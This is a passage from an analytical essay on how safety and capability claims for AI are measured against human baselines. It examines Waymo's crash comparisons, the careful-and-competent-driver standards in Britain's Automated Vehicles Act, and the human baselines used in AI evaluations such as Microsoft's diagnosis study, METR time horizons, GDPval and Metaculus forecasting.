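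Companies may also leave some crashes out of their reports. Waymo says it is highly unlikely to have left out any injury or airbag crashes, because NHTSA requires companies to report them and can act against those that don't. But NHTSA has already reached a settlement with Cruise for failing to report a crash fully. Outside checks would be better than trusting companies to report everything. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, separating driverless from supervised driving.

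In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Institute's president, David Harkey, says the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it supports a standard reporting system that would include airbag deployments and an injury scale (*Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*).

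### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, made several other objections in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. Hawkins quotes its president, Cathy Chase, as writing that 45 percent of the crashes Waymo reports involve no passengers, which automatically lowers the injury rate. She thought it "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from empty cars when the service exists to carry people.

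She is right about the injury rate, as Jang's comparison showed. In the Insurance Institute's study, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 19 percent of the crashes with empty cars and 45 percent of those with occupied ones. If the figure had been 45 percent for all 64 crashes, Waymo would have had about 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, still 61 percent below the human rate of 1.49.

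Waymo replied that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag deployments therefore provide a comparison that doesn't depend on passengers, and they were 95 percent less frequent per mile in Waymo cars than in human-driven ones. An empty car can also injure a pedestrian, and Waymo had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured one.

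A better version of Chase's objection is that empty driving affects the miles as well as the injuries. A robotaxi may have to drive two miles to reach a passenger who wants to go three. If 45 percent of Waymo's miles are empty, the same share as its crashes, then dividing all its injury crashes by only the miles with passengers raises the rate from 0.67 to about 1.2 per million miles. That is 68 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. This calculation puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because the human benchmark still includes the miles taxi drivers travel without passengers.

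The letter also said that about 80 percent of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent for people nationally. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared, 30 percent of Waymo's and 31 percent of people's were front-to-rear, so the campaigners must have counted differently. Even a high share would not show a high rate. In Waymo's injury data, front-to-rear crashes make up 48 percent of Waymo's total and 17 percent of the expected human total, yet Waymo had about half as many of them per mile as expected for human drivers.

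Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "kind of a drop in the bucket", since Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. But the precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo has had and how large the difference is, and hardly at all on its share of American driving. Waymo illustrates this with earlier data, in which its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles, 71 percent fewer than human drivers. That difference would have been statistically significant even if the human benchmark had come from only 10 million miles of driving, and increasing the human data beyond 100 million miles barely changed the confidence interval.

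### Freeways and deaths

Neither source can show how safe driverless cars are on freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways during the Insurance Institute's study, and in June 2026 Waymo still had too few freeway miles for a comparison. Both sources therefore exclude freeway driving by humans too, which makes the comparison fairer but limits it to other roads. In the cities the Insurance Institute studied, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes were on freeways.

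Even with freeways excluded, Waymo's cars and human drivers may have driven on different kinds of roads. About half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least a fifth of human crashes happened. These shares don't measure how much each group drove on each kind of road, but they suggest that Waymo's cars spent a larger share of their time on slow streets. Waymo's adjustment for location corrects for some of this difference. The cities in both studies also get little snow.

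The evidence on deaths is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. But at the human rate they measured, a fleet driving the same distance would have been in only about one fatal crash, and would have had a one in three chance of being in none.

By June 2026 the same human rate would have meant about six fatal crashes. One or none involving Waymo's cars would be reasonable evidence of a lower rate, while two or more would leave the question open. Waymo does not yet publish the number of fatal crashes separately, but it reports a total of three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any still marked "unknown".

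### Failures that are not crashes

Some of the best-known complaints about Waymo concern events that mostly don't appear in crash statistics. Its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and kept doing so after a software update meant to stop it, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). Hawkins reports that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The law firm Witherite Law says that in July San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for new standards on how autonomous vehicles behave during emergencies and major events.

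A delayed ambulance could lead to a death that crash totals don't include. Human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, but none of these reports gives a human rate for comparison.

Other incidents do appear in the crash data. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before impact. Federal agencies opened investigations into this crash and the school bus incidents (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*).

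There are so few driverless cars that a city's crash total would not noticeably change even if they never crashed. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco, equal to about 0.1 percent of the 10.5 billion miles people drove on surface streets in the surrounding urban area. Streetsblog NYC also objects that the data show no citywide benefit, but we should expect that even if the cars are very safe.

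A large robotaxi fleet could have a visible effect on crashes, but it might also add traffic. Waymo says that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because if its injury crash rate is 82 percent below the human rate, replacing one human-driven mile with five robotaxi miles would still mean fewer injury crashes. But this applies only when robotaxis replace human driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds robotaxi miles without removing a human driver from the road.

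### One company's record

All these results are for Waymo. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in June saying that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" to promote its driver assistance. The letter also criticised gaps in the data NHTSA collects.

In the Insurance Institute's study, Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had published the mileage they needed. In 2023, the year Cruise stopped driverless operations, its cars had 38 crashes that people would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 16 over 9.1 million miles. Cruise's cars may have been much more dangerous, or they may simply have driven farther.

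## Which people should a machine be compared with?

The human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study include people who "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", as IIHS president David Harkey said. They form a *status quo baseline*, which includes everyone who does the task now. Depending on the question, the right comparison may instead be a stricter *competent-human baseline*, which includes only people who are attentive, unimpaired and qualified.

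| Question | Whom to compare the machine with |
|---|---|
| Would crashes fall if machines did all the driving? | Everyone who drives now |
| Does the machine drive as well as we expect a licensed person to? | Attentive, unimpaired drivers |
| Should a taxi company replace its drivers? | Its own drivers, on the same kind of trips |
| Is a robotaxi safer than driving a new car? | Drivers of new cars with features such as automatic emergency braking |
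| Will a robotaxi service reduce crashes in this city? | Whoever would otherwise have carried its passengers, including bus drivers |

### A few very dangerous miles

In the invented town of Westham, people drive 100 million miles a year and have 380 crashes, each involving one car. Impaired drivers have 190 of those crashes in only 5 million miles, or 38 per million miles. Sober drivers have the other 190 in 95 million miles, or 2 per million. The town's average is 3.8 per million.

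A company offers Westham a machine that crashes 3 times per million miles. That is 21 percent less often than the average driver and 50 percent more often than a sober one. If the machine did all the town's driving, crashes would fall from 380 to 300, even though it would replace a safer driver on 95 percent of the miles.

If the machine takes over only 5 million miles, the result depends on whose miles they are.

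| Drivers replaced | Their crashes | Machine's crashes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix | 19 | 15 | −4 |
| Only sober drivers | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Only impaired drivers | 190 | 15 | −175 |

If impaired drivers would have driven a share p of the replaced miles, the human crash rate across all the replaced miles is 2 + 36p. That equals the machine's rate of 3 when p is about 2.8 percent. A service that mostly takes people home from bars would easily exceed that share, but one that mostly takes people to work in the morning might not.

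### Why Waymo compares its cars with everyone

Waymo says it compares itself with all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, as researchers normally do for new technology such as automatic emergency braking. It also lacks the data for a stricter comparison. A crash rate for sober drivers requires their mileage, and local records do not separate sober miles from drunk ones. Waymo says there are no suitable public data for taxi and ride-hail drivers either.

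Researchers could try to estimate how often ideal drivers crash by removing risky behaviour from recordings of real driving, as Goodall proposed in 2021. But people who give up one distraction may take up another. In a 2019 study, Flannagan and colleagues found that drivers not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

Waymo has good reasons for using the average driver, but a lack of data doesn't make that the right standard. We can still estimate how much a stricter baseline would matter. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent below its human benchmark. A machine with the same advantage over Westham's average driver would have about 0.68 crashes per million miles, still 66 percent below the sober rate. Sober drivers would match the machine only if the impaired 5 percent of miles produced about 83 percent of all crashes.

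The Insurance Institute estimated in 2020 that perfect perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent a third of crashes. A driver with both advantages might therefore have roughly two-thirds of the average number. In the Institute's 2026 study, Waymo's cars had about one-third, so Waymo probably beats a sober, attentive driver too, though by less than its published percentages suggest. A machine with only 20 percent fewer crashes than average might not beat that driver.

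### A driver who never looks away

Waymo uses a stricter human baseline in simulations, which don't require data on how many miles people have driven. Its model driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes it as "an ideal human state for driving".

The model first estimates when such a driver would react. If the car ahead brakes, the driver initially expects it to keep moving, then sees growing evidence that it is stopping. Waymo's researchers mark when that evidence begins and when it becomes clear. The longer the time between the two, the later the modeled driver reacts, according to a formula that the researchers fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. The modeled driver then brakes, at up to about 85 percent of the acceleration of gravity, and may also swerve.

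*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared this model with the Waymo software of the time, using the same reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, as their earlier study. In 16 simulations, another road user did something unexpected and Waymo's software had to brake hard or swerve.

| Simulated driver | Crashes avoided, out of 16 | Reduction in serious injury risk |
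|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 (75%) | 93% |
| NIEON model | 10 (62.5%) | 84% |

The percentages in the last column are measured against the original crashes, and police had recorded many of the drivers in the full set of crashes as impaired. An attentive driver would have removed most of the risk without any automation. Waymo's software left 7 percent of the original risk and the modeled attentive driver left 16 percent, so the remaining risk was about 56 percent lower with the software.

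Waymo's software avoided only two more crashes out of 16 than the model of an attentive driver, although it also had a lower injury risk in every simulation. A bigger limitation is that the model copies Waymo's driving, including its speed, until the emergency begins, so the comparison tests only emergency reactions. In about 20 other simulations, Waymo's software avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, and the study did not test whether an attentive person would have done the same.

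Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that such a consistently attentive driver "does not exist in the human population". Waymo can also make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its reaction time, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) likens to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. When a company says its machine beats an attentive human, readers need to know how quickly that human reacts.

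### Are professional drivers a higher bar?

People who drive for a living might seem a stricter baseline than the general public. Carol Flannagan and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) made the main attempt to measure them, working with Cruise, General Motors and Virginia Tech. National data include only crashes reported to the police, and UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) describes those data as an unsuitable benchmark for ride-hail driving in a dense city.

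The study that produced the ride-hail crash rate mentioned earlier covered 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, excluding some faster roads. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* added two narrower rates.

| Ride-hail crashes counted | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All | 64.9 |
| Those for which the ride-hail driver was mainly responsible | 32.45 |
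| Those with a meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 |

Cruise calculated the last rate from 66 observed crashes. For the middle rate, it assumed that ride-hail drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

Another set of ride-hail data gives a very different baseline. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover used Uber's reports to a California regulator, which listed 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. They also found 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles for Cruise's driverless cars, or 60.5 per million. Cruise's cars crashed 7 percent less often than ride-hail drivers by the earlier baseline and almost four times as often by this one.

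Different reporting thresholds explain part of this difference, and they probably make the Uber rate too low for a fair comparison. But the baseline from Flannagan's study may be too high. The study's two groups of cars had 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, and the combined estimate is higher than both because the researchers added an allowance for missed crashes. Chen and Shladover suspected that the researchers had also counted some crashes twice.

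Cruise's assumption that human drivers were responsible for about half of their crashes is also doubtful. Cruise said that crash data from one group of cars supported this figure. In Uber's reports, however, the driver was mainly responsible in 23 percent of crashes and the other party in 55 percent, with the rest undetermined. Uber may have been generous to its drivers, but if its figures are roughly right, Cruise made human drivers look worse than they were.

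Ride-hail drivers may be no safer than the average driver. Chen and Shladover note that these drivers are younger than the general population, more often male, and on the road for longer hours, all of which increase their risk. They are still the right baseline for a robotaxi that takes passengers from Uber.

### New cars and buses

A robotaxi is usually a new vehicle, so drivers of new cars are another possible baseline. Waymo says that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that these make up about a quarter of all crashes. A car with this feature should therefore have about 12 percent fewer crashes than one without it, whoever is driving. The Swiss Re study found that comparing Waymo with newer cars made little difference, but the choice of baseline could decide the result for a machine only slightly better than average. Human drivers will also crash less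 as people scrap old cars, so a machine that beats them by 10 percent today could fall behind in a decade.

Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at 10 times the rate of public transport passengers. If robotaxis reduced that risk by 80 percent, their passengers would still die at twice the rate of people on public transport.

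### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The British press release mentioned earlier referred to the average driver, but the law sets a higher standard.

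A vehicle could meet either aim without meeting the other. Westham's machine would make the town safer if it did all the driving, even though it drives worse than a careful person. A machine that drove as well as a careful person would meet the first aim, but it could make the roads more dangerous if it mainly replaced bus trips and added traffic.

The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes how officials arrived at this standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver safer than average. Respondents disagreed about which to use, so the commissions left the choice to ministers. The government later proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed. Some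 wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one.

In its June 2026 draft, the government chose the minimum the Act allows, a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. It argued that this was already higher than average, that nobody had defined anything stricter, and that going beyond international rules would delay the benefits. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted those rules on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

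Members of the public in government workshops often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard more precisely, as a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain's draft instead lists behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and adapting to the weather.

The draft has no numerical target. The government says that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, that some local crash records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to demand a proven crash rate before launch. But the government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. A machine could pass every behavioural test and still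 have a fault that no examiner thought to look for, so the annual monitoring the Act requires will be very important.

Under the draft's tenth principle, human data used to judge a vehicle should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published comparison meets neither condition, since it covers all drivers in American cities. Developers may struggle to find data that meet both, for the reasons Waymo gives.

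Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2026 the part of the Act on authorising vehicles still had no legal effect, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport department plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to the website Net Zero Compare.

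Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported that a permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but that no service was using it in early September. London's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve runs through Uber, have private hire licences that require a human driver. A driverless service there would also need consent from the city's transport authority. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee said that operators base their safety claims on results from American cities, and that it was not convinced these would carry over to London's complex roads.

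### Is better than average good enough?

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect machines would lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, they modelled road deaths under policies that allowed automated vehicles once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. The 10 percent policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all the conditions they tried in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter quotes these results in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

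Starting early can save lives. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and machines could take over a quarter of the driving. Machines that are 10 percent safer would save 1,000 lives a year. If the country waits ten years for better machines, it loses the 10,000 lives that the early ones would have saved, and it ends up with the same better machines either way.

That last assumption could be wrong. A few terrible crashes early on might turn the public against the technology and delay the better machines. British survey research lends this worry some weight, since it found that requiring machines to drive better than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

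The argument also depends on whom the early machines replace. In Westham, a machine 10 percent better than average has 3.42 crashes per million miles. It reduces crashes only if impaired drivers would have driven at least 3.9 percent of the miles it takes over, not far below the town's average of 5 percent. If its first customers are mostly careful people who like new technology, crashes will rise.

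Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), took a similar position to Kalra and Groves in July 2026. "Progress, not perfection, must be the standard", he said in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). But a competent-human standard does not demand perfection. Westham's sober drivers are 47 percent safer than its average driver, which puts them between Kalra and Groves's 10 percent and 75 percent policies. We already expect competence of people, since driving slightly better than an average that includes drunk drivers would not be enough to pass a driving test.

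Streetsblog USA objects to the human baseline, calling "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". It would rather see investment in public transport, which is safer and reduces traffic. Kalra and Groves compared different dates for introducing automated vehicles, so their results cannot show whether machines would save more lives than better buses, roads or ordinary cars. In Westham, preventing impaired driving without automation would reduce the crash rate to 2 per million miles, compared with the machine's 3.

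Waymo replies that society does not have to choose, because private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would benefit its passengers too. This is a good answer about money but a less convincing one about political attention. Homendy thought the promise of self-driving cars was already drawing attention away from the Safe System approach.

The choice between these thresholds matters less for Waymo in its present cities than it did in 2017. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes exceeds Kalra and Groves's 75 percent threshold, although they were modelling deaths, for which Waymo's evidence is much weaker. The choice matters more for a new company whose cars are 10 or 20 percent safer than the average driver, because those cars could still be less safe than a sober driver.

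## Are claims that AI outperforms people at knowledge work fairly measured?

Researchers can compare driverless cars with an existing record of human driving, because police write up crashes and governments estimate mileage. Nobody keeps a similar count of the mistakes in a country's legal briefs or sales forecasts, so researchers who want to compare AI with people at office work usually have to recruit people and test them. The researchers choose how skilled the participants are, how long they get and what they may look up, and each choice can change the human score.

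In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist of good practice. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. The checklist covers designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, so it can also guide new studies.

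*HumanVQA* (2026), a narrower audit, examined reports on 101 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. Someone who scores 80 percent after ten seconds per picture might score 95 percent after a minute, so a reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether the AI has outperformed people working quickly or people given more time.

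*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard. The developers supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

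A small sample of people is a problem even if the report is complete. Suppose five people take a test and average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of the group they came from runs from about 51 to 89 percent. An AI that scores 80 percent has beaten the average of those five, but it may be no better than the average of the whole group.

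Improving the human baseline may shrink the AI's lead or widen it. Bored volunteers who rush through a test make AI look better than it is, while leading experts can make it look worse than it would compared with the people who normally do the job.

Both happen in four prominent comparisons. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system against doctors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses how long people take to do tasks to measure how hard a task AI can do, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *GDPval* (2026) tests AI models on the kind of work that professionals do in 44 occupations. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI bots on the forecasting website Metaculus.

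| Comparison | The people | Their conditions | Who or what graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21 generalist doctors, median 12 years' experience | No outside resources; no time limit | OpenAI's o3 model | AI 80% correct, doctors 20% |
| METR | Skilled people new to the project, such as contractors | METR timed them | Mostly automatic checks | AI does half the tasks that take people up to 27 hours |
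| GDPval | Professionals averaging 14 years' experience | About 7 hours' work per task | Other experts, without knowing which work was the AI's | Best model as good or better in 47.6% of comparisons (2025) |
| Metaculus | 10 hand-picked professional forecasters | Same questions as the bots | What actually happened | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question |

### Doctors without their books

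Nori and colleagues built their test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file gives only the information they request. The doctor or AI then commits to one diagnosis. The o3 model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

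Microsoft's system has a single language model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. Running on o3, it got 80 percent of the cases right at an average cost of about $2,400 in tests and visits. The human doctors averaged 20 percent at $2,963. The best of them got 41 percent right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 49 percent with only simple instructions.

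Chance can't explain a gap that wide. The doctors saw 56 of the 304 cases, and the sampling error on a score near 80 percent from 56 cases is only about 10 points either way. Comparing scores on the same 56 cases would help the AI, because its headline score covers all 304 and AI systems generally did better on those 56.

The doctors' working conditions are a bigger problem. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, AI models or any other outside resource, with good reason, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. But the ban put only the doctors at a disadvantage, since those who would normally look up a rare syndrome had to work from memory, while a language model could still use whatever medical literature it absorbed in training. The doctors were also all generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

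The doctors may also have been hurrying. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The average doctor did about 36 very hard cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours of work.

It mattered little that o3 graded diagnoses it had helped to make. Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from people, and disagreed with o3 on five. In four of the five, o3 had been too strict.

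Every patient in the study had an illness that was hard to diagnose, so the study could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and ten have a rare disease. A system that correctly identifies eight of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others raises about 50 false alarms. Testing it on only the ten sick patients would miss all of those false alarms.

Nori and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They call the doctors' results "a first-order approximation" and ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. But they title one section "Explaining superhuman performance", and their evidence doesn't show that the performance was superhuman. It supports the narrower claim that, on hard published cases, the system diagnosed far better than generalists working alone and without references. Access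 to references would presumably have raised the doctors' 20 percent score, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR mostly uses people to measure how difficult a task is. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's *time horizon*. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

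A system with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't mean AI can do any 27-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that its human times are for somebody with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. If an employee who knows the project would need a third as long, the system's horizon is only nine hours of that employee's time.

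Another flaw in the human times makes AI look weaker than it is. METR averages only the attempts in which people succeeded, as a pseudonymous analyst points out (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Suppose five people try a task. Two finish it, in four and six hours, and three give up after eight hours each. By METR's method this is a five-hour task, but the five people spent 34 hours to get two solutions, an average of 17 hours per solution. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

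Other errors could make the horizons too long or too short. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and if METR's recruits were unusually fast or slow by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. For a system with a measured horizon of 27 hours, the correct figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only a little over four months of growth in AI horizons.

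The measured pace of AI improvement seems reliable, since it changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this possible bias remains untested. If METR did this, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving even faster than METR reports.

The same increase in human time doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. The increase in difficulty from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much smaller than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

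METR's latest tests include some work that a computer can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation design result is poor, but it would be more informative if we knew how often people's proposals are useful, since most of them probably aren't either.

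On coding and optimisation, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The claim of rapid progress holds for well-specified technical tasks. METR has much less evidence on work that depends on judgement, and most of it so far favours people.

### Documents judged blind

GDPval is the closest of the four to ordinary office work. Professionals built the tasks from their own jobs, and other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. These experts rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

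OpenAI published the first GDPval results in September 2025. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work 47.6 percent of the time over 220 tasks (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date. The version of GDPval published at a 2026 conference still described the best models as "approaching" industry experts.

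Because this measure includes ties, parity is higher than the 50 percent most readers will assume. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks, and graders call 20 percent of the comparisons ties. Each professional wins 40 percent, so each is "as good or better" 60 percent of the time. If the share of ties is t, parity is at (1 + t)/2. With 20 percent ties, a model could score 55 percent while winning only 35 percent of the comparisons and losing 45 percent to the experts.

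The 47.6 percent figure is also subject to chance. If each of the 220 tasks counts as one comparison, its 95 percent confidence interval extends almost 7 points either way.

Comparing the AI with a professional who has 14 years' experience puts it at a disadvantage, because in many offices a junior colleague would have done the task. A model that does slightly worse than the expert may well do better than the junior colleague.

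A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse the work was. A report that loses because of clumsy phrasing counts the same as one that loses because of a ruinous error. Appearance may also sway graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude stood out for aesthetics and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 led in expertise and accuracy. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the test leaves out parts of office work such as asking what the client meant and revising a draft.

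OpenAI's claim about speed is the weakest. It said that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but The Decoder notes that this counts only computing time and fees. At that speed, a model finishes a seven-hour task in about four minutes. If someone then spent an hour checking each result, and an expert redid the task whenever the model's work was worse, which at Claude's score is 52 percent of the time, the average task would take 4.7 hours, a saving of about a third. Assuming that every worse result must be redone is too pessimistic, because slightly worse work is often good enough, but with any realistic time for checking, the gain is still far less than a hundredfold.

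### Forecasters and bots

Metaculus has the fairest of the four comparisons. Forecasters give probabilities for future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and are judged by what happens. Nobody has to decide whose work looks better, and neither side can have memorised the answers.

In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, which avoided choosing bots that had merely been lucky on the shared ones. It then combined each side's forecasts, for example by taking the median for yes-or-no questions, so that it was comparing two teams.

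The human baseline was strong because Metaculus picks its professionals by hand (Metaculus' *FutureEval*). The AI side also had financial backing. Bot makers competed for $50,000 in spring, and for the summer round Metaculus helped pay for their models and searches, with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (*Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*).

Wilson reports that in summer the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 points on either side of the measured gap, so either team could be several points better. But the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and chance is a poor explanation for a drop that large.

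The result still depends on the scoring method. In spring the professionals beat the bots on 64 percent of the questions but led by only 1.25 points on average, because the bots tended to win by larger margins. A win rate like GDPval's would have made that round look like a clear human victory. Individual rankings also favour people. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

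The result also depends on which AI systems are compared. A team of all 274 summer bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. The claim that AI forecasts as well as professionals therefore applies only to the best ten systems, and only to questions whose outcomes are known within a few months.

An inattentive crowd is a much easier baseline. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 people in Metaculus's spring 2026 Cup, a contest open to the public. That put it in the top 3 percent, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions, which is in the bottom half.

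The same analysis gives October 2025 figures for ForecastBench, a forecasting test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. By then, AI models were outperforming the median member of the public but trailing *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 70 percent forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.09.

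A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that this comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. It's a good objection, because combining forecasts usually improves them. In Metaculus's spring round, the best bot on its own lost to the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2.

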